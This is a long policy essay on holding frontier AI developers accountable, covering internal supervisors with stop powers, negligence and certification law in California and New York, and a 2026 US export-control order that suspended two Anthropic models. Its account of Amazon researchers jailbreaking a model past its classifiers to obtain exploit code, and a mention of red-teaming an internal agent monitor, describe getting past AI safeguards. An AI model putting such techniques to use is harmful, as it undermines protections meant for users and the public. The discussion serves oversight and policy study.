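An adequate answer names a person and gives a date and a number that someone else can measure. It also describes a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or states that nobody has done either. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra would fail on the first point because the public still doesn't know who made the final decision.

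The paper proposes a supervisor instead of an evaluator. This would be a team inside each developer with an employee's access, independent funding and the authority to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step.

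Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision depends on more than having examiners on site. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. They add that, as far as they can tell, no developer has said who outside the company can stop anything.

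The proposal has three steps. A developer would first publish who holds each power, which it could do alone and without revealing anything useful to a competitor. A contract would then give an outsider the power to impose a stop. Finally, a statute would bind developers that refused to sign. The contract's stops would take effect only once enough developers had joined, because otherwise the first to sign would fall behind the rest.

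Their precedent for the contract is the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments with one another before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Government supervision came later. Expulsion harmed a bank because it relied on the other members to settle its payments, whereas frontier developers don't rely on their rivals in that way. The authors accept that a developer might leave the contract or move the work abroad if stopping were expensive, and suggest that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business.

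To support starting small, the paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees and quarantine to the Trial of the Pyx, in which a jury of goldsmiths tests the Royal Mint's coins. The authors say almost all of them began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The list is weak evidence for this, because the authors chose the examples to illustrate their principles, and their table matches each one to a question without recording how it began. Some entries also don't fit the claim. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, began inspecting each other's missile sites under a treaty that neither could have carried out alone. The authors do say the examples are analogies rather than evidence, and they disclose that three authors work on tools for reviewing decisions.

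### Is an untested power to stop only a claim?

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact." OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board, which Microsoft bypassed in 2022, is an example. Anyone who had read only the board's rules would have overestimated its power.

A supervisor's power to block a model can work even if it is never used. A developer that expects the supervisor to block a model with weak safeguards may fix them before asking for approval. If a supervisor has never blocked a model, its power could therefore be very effective or worthless.

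When a supervisor has not stopped any releases, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether its power to do so is real or only exists on paper. Suppose the outsider initially thinks the two are equally likely, and a real supervisor would have a 20% chance of blocking each contested release. A real supervisor would then have a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of stopping none of five releases, while a supervisor without real power would never stop any. After five releases without a stop, the outsider should therefore put the chance that the power is real at 0.33 / (0.33 + 1), or about 25%. If developers usually fix their models in advance, so that a real supervisor would block only 5% of them, the same record leaves the chance at about 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%.

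The authors anticipate part of this problem. They think counting the decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than counting stops, which they don't treat as a score. They also accept a test in place of real use. An observer could have the supervisor halt an internal model without warning, time how long it takes to go offline, and record whether anyone tries to override the order. Such a test would have been useful for the joint board.

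A drill can't show whether the supervisor would give the same order with a finished product waiting and billions of dollars at stake. The paper's banking example points to this difficulty. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA would have passed a test based only on whether it had ever used its powers.

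The claim is therefore sound advice for outsiders, who shouldn't give a developer much credit for a power that nobody has seen work. It goes too far if it means that an unused power has no effect. A supervisor with real power to stop something can also restrict it wrongly, and judging supervisors by how often they block things would encourage that. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose short emergency stops that only the independent body could extend, a fast right of appeal, and a public record of every override.

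### Who pays, and who can do the work

Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions, and the firm approved books that hid how badly Enron was doing. An evaluator who depends on a developer's money has a similar reason to be lenient. METR says that it accepts no payment for assessing risk, though companies give it free access to their models. It still depends on their goodwill, because a developer that dislikes one report can offer less access for the next.

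Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a more direct conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture may do the job honestly, but a harsh report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

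Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers pay into one fund run by an independent body. No developer could then punish its evaluator by withholding a fee. However, evaluators would still depend on developers for access, and the developers together could still let the fund run short.

Money doesn't solve the shortage of people, at least not quickly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says that an employee's access brings an employee's volume of documents, and that they could spend most of their time keeping up with it. His company works in security, so he may have an interest in more auditing, but the investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. Three researchers spent six days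 at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The same few organisations are now in demand across the industry. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods may lead it to miss the same problem at both. The accord adds to the demand because all six signatories need auditors at about the same time. A large consultancy can supply staff faster than a nonprofit can, but it is more likely to have other business with the developer. Former employees of the developers have the right skills, but they may still own shares in the company or want to protect friends there. OpenAI's programme has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

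### Influence without a veto

One reply to Rosenbacke and colleagues is that evaluators don't need to stop a release if they start testing early enough. Fixing a fault is cheaper before launch than after, and a developer won't want a critical report to appear in the same week as its new model. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unfinished models since GPT-4.

Pointing out a problem to the developer sometimes works. METR reports that in early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody at Anthropic had a reason to want those weaknesses to remain, so an evaluator could do a lot of good just by reporting them.

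Outside evaluators have less influence when the developer understands their criticism and disagrees with it. The company will probably fix a filter if the evaluator in the hospital case finds a way around it. But if she says no filter is good enough and the model should stay inside the company for a year, she is asking the company to give up a year of sales on her judgment. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they may produce useful findings without addressing whether to release a particular model.

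Early influence is also hard for outsiders to see, because a launch looks much the same whether the developer changed the model after a private warning or ignored the warning. The count of changed decisions that Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend would help. A developer could publish how many objections its evaluators raised before each release and how many led to a change, and the evaluators could confirm the numbers without revealing confidential details.

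## What would a statutory standard of care require?

An evaluator who thinks a release is reckless can warn the company and sometimes the public, but a court can make the company's executives testify under oath and make the company pay for the harm. To decide whether the company is liable, the court applies a standard of care, the level of caution the law requires of someone in the developer's position. Ordinary negligence law already holds developers to such a standard. A statute could make it more specific, or let the state enforce it before a model harms anyone.

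### What an injured person has to prove

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill, states that people in California are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The committee's reasons for the rule are that it compensates victims and that the prospect of paying makes people more careful.

Suppose the company in the invented hospital case releases its model, a gang uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Her family would have to prove four things:

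- **Duty:** the company owed the patient a duty to be careful.
- **Breach:** it was less careful than the law required.
- **Causation:** its carelessness led to her death.
- **Damage:** she suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Damage is easy to prove here, but duty is harder because the patient never used the model and a criminal carried out the attack. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime. They are more willing if the crime was foreseeable, and the fact that the company's own testers had broken into a simulated hospital would support a claim that this one was. The company would dispute causation by arguing that the gang could have used a rival's model. The court would then have to consider marginal risk again, this time for a single attack that has already happened.

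Breach is where the court judges the release decision itself.

### The Hand formula

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the useful version of his formula looks at the reduction in probability, Δ*P*. Omitting a precaution is careless if:

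*B* < Δ*P* × *L*

Suppose that delaying a model to improve its safeguards would cost $50 million, including what users lose by waiting, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If the delay cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, so the developer must wait. If it cuts the probability by only 0.01 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so the developer may release the model at once. The expected loss prevented equals the cost of the delay when the reduction is 0.05 percentage points, or 1 chance in 2,000.

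Nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. If *n* similar releases pass without one, statisticians can be 95% confident that the risk per release is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 releases without a catastrophe. At 50 releases a year, that would take 120 years, and the later models would have little in common with the earlier ones. Testers can measure parts of the risk, such as how often an attack gets past a filter, but they have to guess how many people will attack and how well the victims will defend themselves. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, which is the gap between a risk that requires waiting and one that permits release.

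The formula therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between Anna and Ben. Releasing the hospital model would be reasonable if her estimate of the risk is right and careless if his is. A court would have to decide whose estimate to believe.

The formula is more useful for comparing precautions. Suppose giving the model to defenders first would cost the developer $10 million and cut the risk by 0.08 percentage points. The law would require this step, because it would prevent an expected $80 million of harm. Extending it to the full delay would cost another $40 million and cut the risk by only another 0.02 points, worth $20 million, so the law would no longer require the full delay. Comparing precautions also helps the patient's family, who needn't prove that the company should have withheld the model, only that it skipped some step that was clearly worth its cost.

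David would still object because the formula adds everyone's gains and losses together, and the family gets nothing if the release was reasonable. Strict liability would suit him better, because a developer would then pay for the harm its model caused however careful it had been. The developer, rather than a court, would have to estimate Δ*P*. But the developer would also pay for accidents that no sensible precaution could have prevented, which could discourage it from releasing useful models.

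### Is it enough to do what everyone else does?

A judge who can't calculate how much care was due may look at what others in the same business do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed a forecast that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, and that courts must have the last word on what is required.

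Courts have traditionally treated doctors differently. A patient who sues for malpractice usually needs another doctor to testify that the treatment fell below what competent doctors customarily do. If the doctor followed the profession's custom, the jury normally can't decide that the custom itself is careless. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court found two eye doctors negligent even though they had followed custom. Eye doctors at the time rarely tested patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affected about 1 in 25,000 people of that age. The court ruled against the two doctors because the test was cheap and harmless. Few other courts followed the decision, although some states have since given medical custom less weight.

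Deferring to doctors makes sense because they train for years, need a licence, and base their customs on the treatment of very large numbers of patients. Frontier developers look more like the tug companies. The developers' customs are only a few years old and come from a handful of competitors, and a company that skips a precaution saves money. If custom set the legal standard, developers could lower it by all dropping the same safeguard.

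Industry custom can still count against a developer that does less than its rivals. If four companies test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons and a fifth doesn't, the fifth will find it hard to argue that testing was impractical. A professional norm can therefore gain some legal force without a statute.

### From a release ban to disclosure

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of care on developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. The bill's text is in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards.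 The developer could not have released the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. Critical harm included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model for anything other than training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company couldn't avoid it by using a dangerous model only internally.

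The bill didn't specify how large a risk was unreasonable. Anna and Ben would agree that a $2 billion attack on hospitals was a critical harm but still disagree about whether the model could be released. The bill did list factors for courts to consider, including how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. These factors were relevant but not conclusive, as custom was for Hand in *The T.J. Hooper*.

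The biggest change from ordinary negligence was that California's attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt. Each developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit and a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks. He then sought advice from a group of academics. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended more transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harms. It took no position on any particular bill.

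Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It makes major AI companies disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, 2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which gives officials some information about those models that the public doesn't get.

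SB 53 replaces a general duty of care with a duty to follow a framework of rules that the developer wrote. This is stronger than a voluntary promise, since the state can penalise a company that ignores its own framework. But a developer can change the framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could loosen a rule while a finished model was waiting for release. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company is less likely to break a vague promise. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make this a separate duty.

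New York moved in the same direction with its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments they passed in early 2026 removed the ban and aligned most of the act with SB 53. The final law keeps a short deadline for reporting incidents and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

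| | Bans release at unreasonable risk? | Harm that counts | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations |
| RAISE Act as passed | Yes | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
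| SB 53 | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53's penalties fell along with its duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A company that expects to earn far more than that from an early launch will probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

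A broad duty may be worth keeping even though nobody can say exactly what it requires. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as a requirement that models be safe, with specific rules, such as a requirement to run a named test. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that governments start mainly with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write more rules as knowledge improves. This advice depends partly on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. California and New York have instead made detailed rules about disclosure and left the level of safety largely to developers. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but courts normally use it only after somebody has been harmed.

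### Certification in return for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes reducing the role of negligence suits. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of them, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return it would get a safe harbour, meaning that people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could not sue it for damages.

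The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for instance if the model escaped during internal testing. A private body might attract customers by being lenient, so the commission could revoke its licence, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. Ball thinks this would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. It might also discourage the commission from acting, since revoking one licence could expose several major companies to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong.

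Ball mainly argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used its lines. He also imagines a world of apes where one finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything people later do with their minds.

The comparison is a better argument against strict liability than against negligence, because under negligence a seller who took reasonable care owes nothing. Also, a phone company can't usually tell which calls are fraudulent, whereas the developer of a hosted model can screen requests and block some of the dangerous ones. Ball would probably reply that juries won't distinguish between the two kinds of liability. He expects any liability regime to become strict in practice for open-weight models, since a plaintiff could always argue that a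 closed model would have been safer.

California considered a similar scheme in SB 813. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his paper, in which he says the views are his own.

The hospital lawsuit would have gone differently under successive versions of the bill. In March 2025, certification was a complete defence unless the company had intended the harm. The family would have lost even if they could prove carelessness, so the California Senate Judiciary Committee called the protection near-total immunity. It also warned that certifying bodies competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. In April, the bill's author agreed to a weaker rule, a rebuttable presumption. The court would then have assumed that a certified developer had been careful, but the family could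 have brought evidence that it hadn't. The bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later draft removed this presumption too.

The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 no longer included a safe harbour. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court may consider that a developer passed an audit under a recognised standard, though the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is close to what California's trial lawyers asked for in 2025, when they argued that courts could already take good standards into account.

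Certification has also become less ambitious. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", and using one is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law's audits check the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. A developer could pass one by following its SB 53 framework properly, and the audit would not assess whether releasing a particular model was reasonable. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed the auditor register into law at the same time.

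Voluntary audits may still become hard to refuse, because if most developers get audited, a lawyer can ask a jury why the defendant didn't. BSA, a software industry group whose members include Adobe, opposed the bill partly because it gives weight in lawsuits to standards that it doesn't define. But for people who want developers to accept more outside scrutiny, the pressure to get audited may be the law's most useful effect.

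### Can judges and juries do this well?

Ball points out that if courts apply a general duty of care, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI will write the first real standards for releasing models. They will do so in whatever order cases arrive, and one unusual case could shape the rules for the whole industry. People may also sue the company with the most money instead of the one most at fault. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent that ran partly on one of Anthropic's models. If it had harmed someone in the United States, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

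Courts regularly decide technical disputes about surgery, aircraft and medicines by hearing experts from both sides. They may also be better placed than the developer to hear from people with relevant knowledge. Carla's knowledge of hospital suppliers might never reach a company's safety committee, but a lawyer for the patient's family would have a strong reason to find her and call her to testify.

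Unlike outside evaluators, a court can also force a company to answer questions and hand over its internal messages, and can penalise it if it refuses. This fits the definition of accountability better than anything companies have agreed to voluntarily. But Ball notes that most injury claims are dismissed or settled, and very few reach trial. A settlement may keep the evidence secret and sets no precedent. He also cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims, with much of the rest going to lawyers and administration.

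A more serious weakness is that courts judge a decision after they know how it turned out. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of this knowledge in 1995. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and 24% said it should. They told others that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed. Of these, 57% found the city negligent, although both groups otherwise had the same information about the risk. In a later study, knowing an outcome also affected experienced federal judges' estimates of how predictable it had been.

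A jury that knows a patient died may therefore decide that Ben was obviously right, even if Anna's estimate was the better one at the time. Developers could protect themselves a little by writing down, before each release, what they expected and which precautions they had rejected, and these records would be useful to everyone else too. But a company's lawyers may advise it to write down less, because a memo that discusses a danger is evidence that the company knew about it.

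### Harm that no developer could pay for

Negligence law makes a company careful by threatening to make it pay, but a company can't pay more than it has. In the example of the $100 billion catastrophe, suppose that the developer has $20 billion and would bear the whole $50 million cost of a delay. The delay cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so the Hand formula requires it. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion in court, so for its owners the delay prevents an expected loss of only $20 million (0.001 × $20 billion). If they look only at the money, they will release the model. The threat of a lawsuit would make waiting worthwhile only if the company had at least $50 billion to lose.

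This matters most for small companies and the worst disasters. But even a large developer may be unable to compensate victims, since much of its wealth may consist of its market value, which a catastrophe could wipe out before it pays anyone.

A government could require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would want to inspect a model before covering it and might charge less for better safeguards. But they have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and no private insurer could cover the largest catastrophes. Ball notes that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

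Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another solution in 2024. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. The developer would then pay while it still had the money. But the court would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, which is also the problem with the Hand formula.

### Who pays when a useful model stays locked up?

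The patient's family can sue if the developer releases the model. If the developer withholds it, a hospital that could have used it to repair its software has no claim, because developers generally have no legal duty to offer a product to anyone. Liability therefore raises the developer's cost of wrongly releasing a model but not of wrongly restricting one.

Suppose that Anna is right. The release is worth $50 million to society and carries $20 million in expected harm, for a net benefit of $30 million. The developer's own profit would be $15 million. If courts applied the Hand formula perfectly, they would find the release reasonable and the developer would owe nothing. But suppose that, after a $2 billion attack, a jury would wrongly find the developer careless four times out of five. Its expected liability is then 0.01 × 0.8 × $2 billion, or $16 million. That is more than its profit, so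 it withholds the model and society loses the $30 million net benefit.

A developer facing liability may thus be too cautious if it can afford to pay for the harm, because it pays for accidents but keeps only part of the benefit. It may be too reckless if the possible harm is far larger than its assets. A safe harbour like Ball's would reduce excessive caution, but it would leave the injured patients to bear their own losses. His paper also suggests limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage. That would reduce liability where excessive caution is most likely and keep it in place for the largest disasters. It would give David no reason to drop his objection, however, unless some other fund compensated the patients.

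## Can a government order a model off the market?

A government with the power to order a model offline can act within hours, whereas a lawsuit over a wrongful release can take years, and the model may stay on sale in the meantime. The US government used such a power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic take down its two newest models under export controls, the rules on what people may send abroad. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

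### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had already shared Claude Mythos Preview. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials did not object.

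Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, was testing Fable 5 when its researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

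On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and Anthropic refused. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The Decoder instead reports that the 90 minutes began with the written order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, had also phoned Dario Amodei at President Trump's direction. After reading the order, Amodei realised he would have to take the models offline and called back. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick told him that this was the goal. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

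Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. A Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the letter's main sentence. The order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a French engineer working in California, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, but his letter did not mention a shutdown.

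US citizens and permanent residents inside the country could still have used the models legally. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A firm whose software sent requests to Fable 5 lost access to it even if all its staff were American. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Fable 5's filters include smaller AI systems called classifiers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who got slightly past the filters would probably reach only harmless material.

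Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considers this routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that all could do it. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask an AI, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

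*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model. He said they used export controls as a last resort when it refused, and he accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety.

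Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about what else the method could get Fable 5 to do. The researchers might have stopped at easy flaws that any model could find, while an attacker could have used the same method on harder ones that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but it hasn't published them, so outsiders can check only Anthropic's case.

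Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. This is a strong objection because every developer's safeguards have failures of this kind. Anthropic still said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

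### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Over the next two weeks, the company proposed changes to its safeguards. The National Security Agency and the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found these changes insufficient and asked for more, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for organisations listed in an annex to his letter, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to Quartz (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that their foreign employees could use it too. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because it had few users and the government knew who they were. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Washington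 Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The suspension lasted 18 days if it ended when the government lifted the order, or 19 if it ended when the public regained access to Fable 5. Axios reaches 20 by counting both 12 June and 1 July.

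*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (techpartner.news) reports, citing the letter, that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models and to work with the government on protocols. In its own, longer list of commitments, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

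Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but Fable 5 now flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If Anthropic is right about the technique, its users got a slightly worse product, and the government prevented only something that eight other models would do.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's claim that CAISI had found the company's changes insufficient. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were better than anyone else's but still not good enough for a model this capable.

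### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports on national security grounds. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Extending one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

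Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One covers exports that would help military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. That is an odd basis for denying access to civilians in a country like Denmark, and Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

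A more basic question is whether Anthropic exported anything. A developer that sends a model's weights abroad has clearly exported them, but users of a hosted model receive only its answers. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology itself, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, takes this as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover remote access.

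The government has two plausible replies. One is that access to a model may give away some of its technology, because foreign laboratories could use distillation. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But the Harvard Law Review points out that someone can also recover a finished program's source code, with difficulty, and the rules still don't treat handing over the program as a deemed export.

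The other reply is that some of the answers are exports. Export regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover a model's instructions for an attack. This would support a licence requirement for some answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including harmless uses such as help with tax forms. To justify that, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so its legal case would depend on the disputed jailbreak.

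An order covering only the weights would have had a stronger legal basis but been much less useful. Customers could have kept using Fable 5, while Anthropic would have had to shut out foreign researchers who worked on the weights, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, as they do with chips. This is a good objection to controls on published weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint because, as Tech Policy Press observes, the technology stays in one place while people everywhere can use it. Anthropic could therefore shut the whole service down less than five hours after the order arrived.

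### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic had a few hours' notice by phone and no written explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. S&P Global (2026) also quotes Kessler as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

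Officials gave different accounts of what would end the suspension. Sacks hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw so that Fable 5 could return to general release, InfoQ (2026) reports. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could work only on the first of these conditions. Without written reasons for an order, a developer can't be sure which condition it has to meet.

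On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a dozen questions in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would justify lifting the order, and who would decide. They also asked whether he had skipped a public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. A developer could reasonably expect most of these answers on the day it receives such an order.

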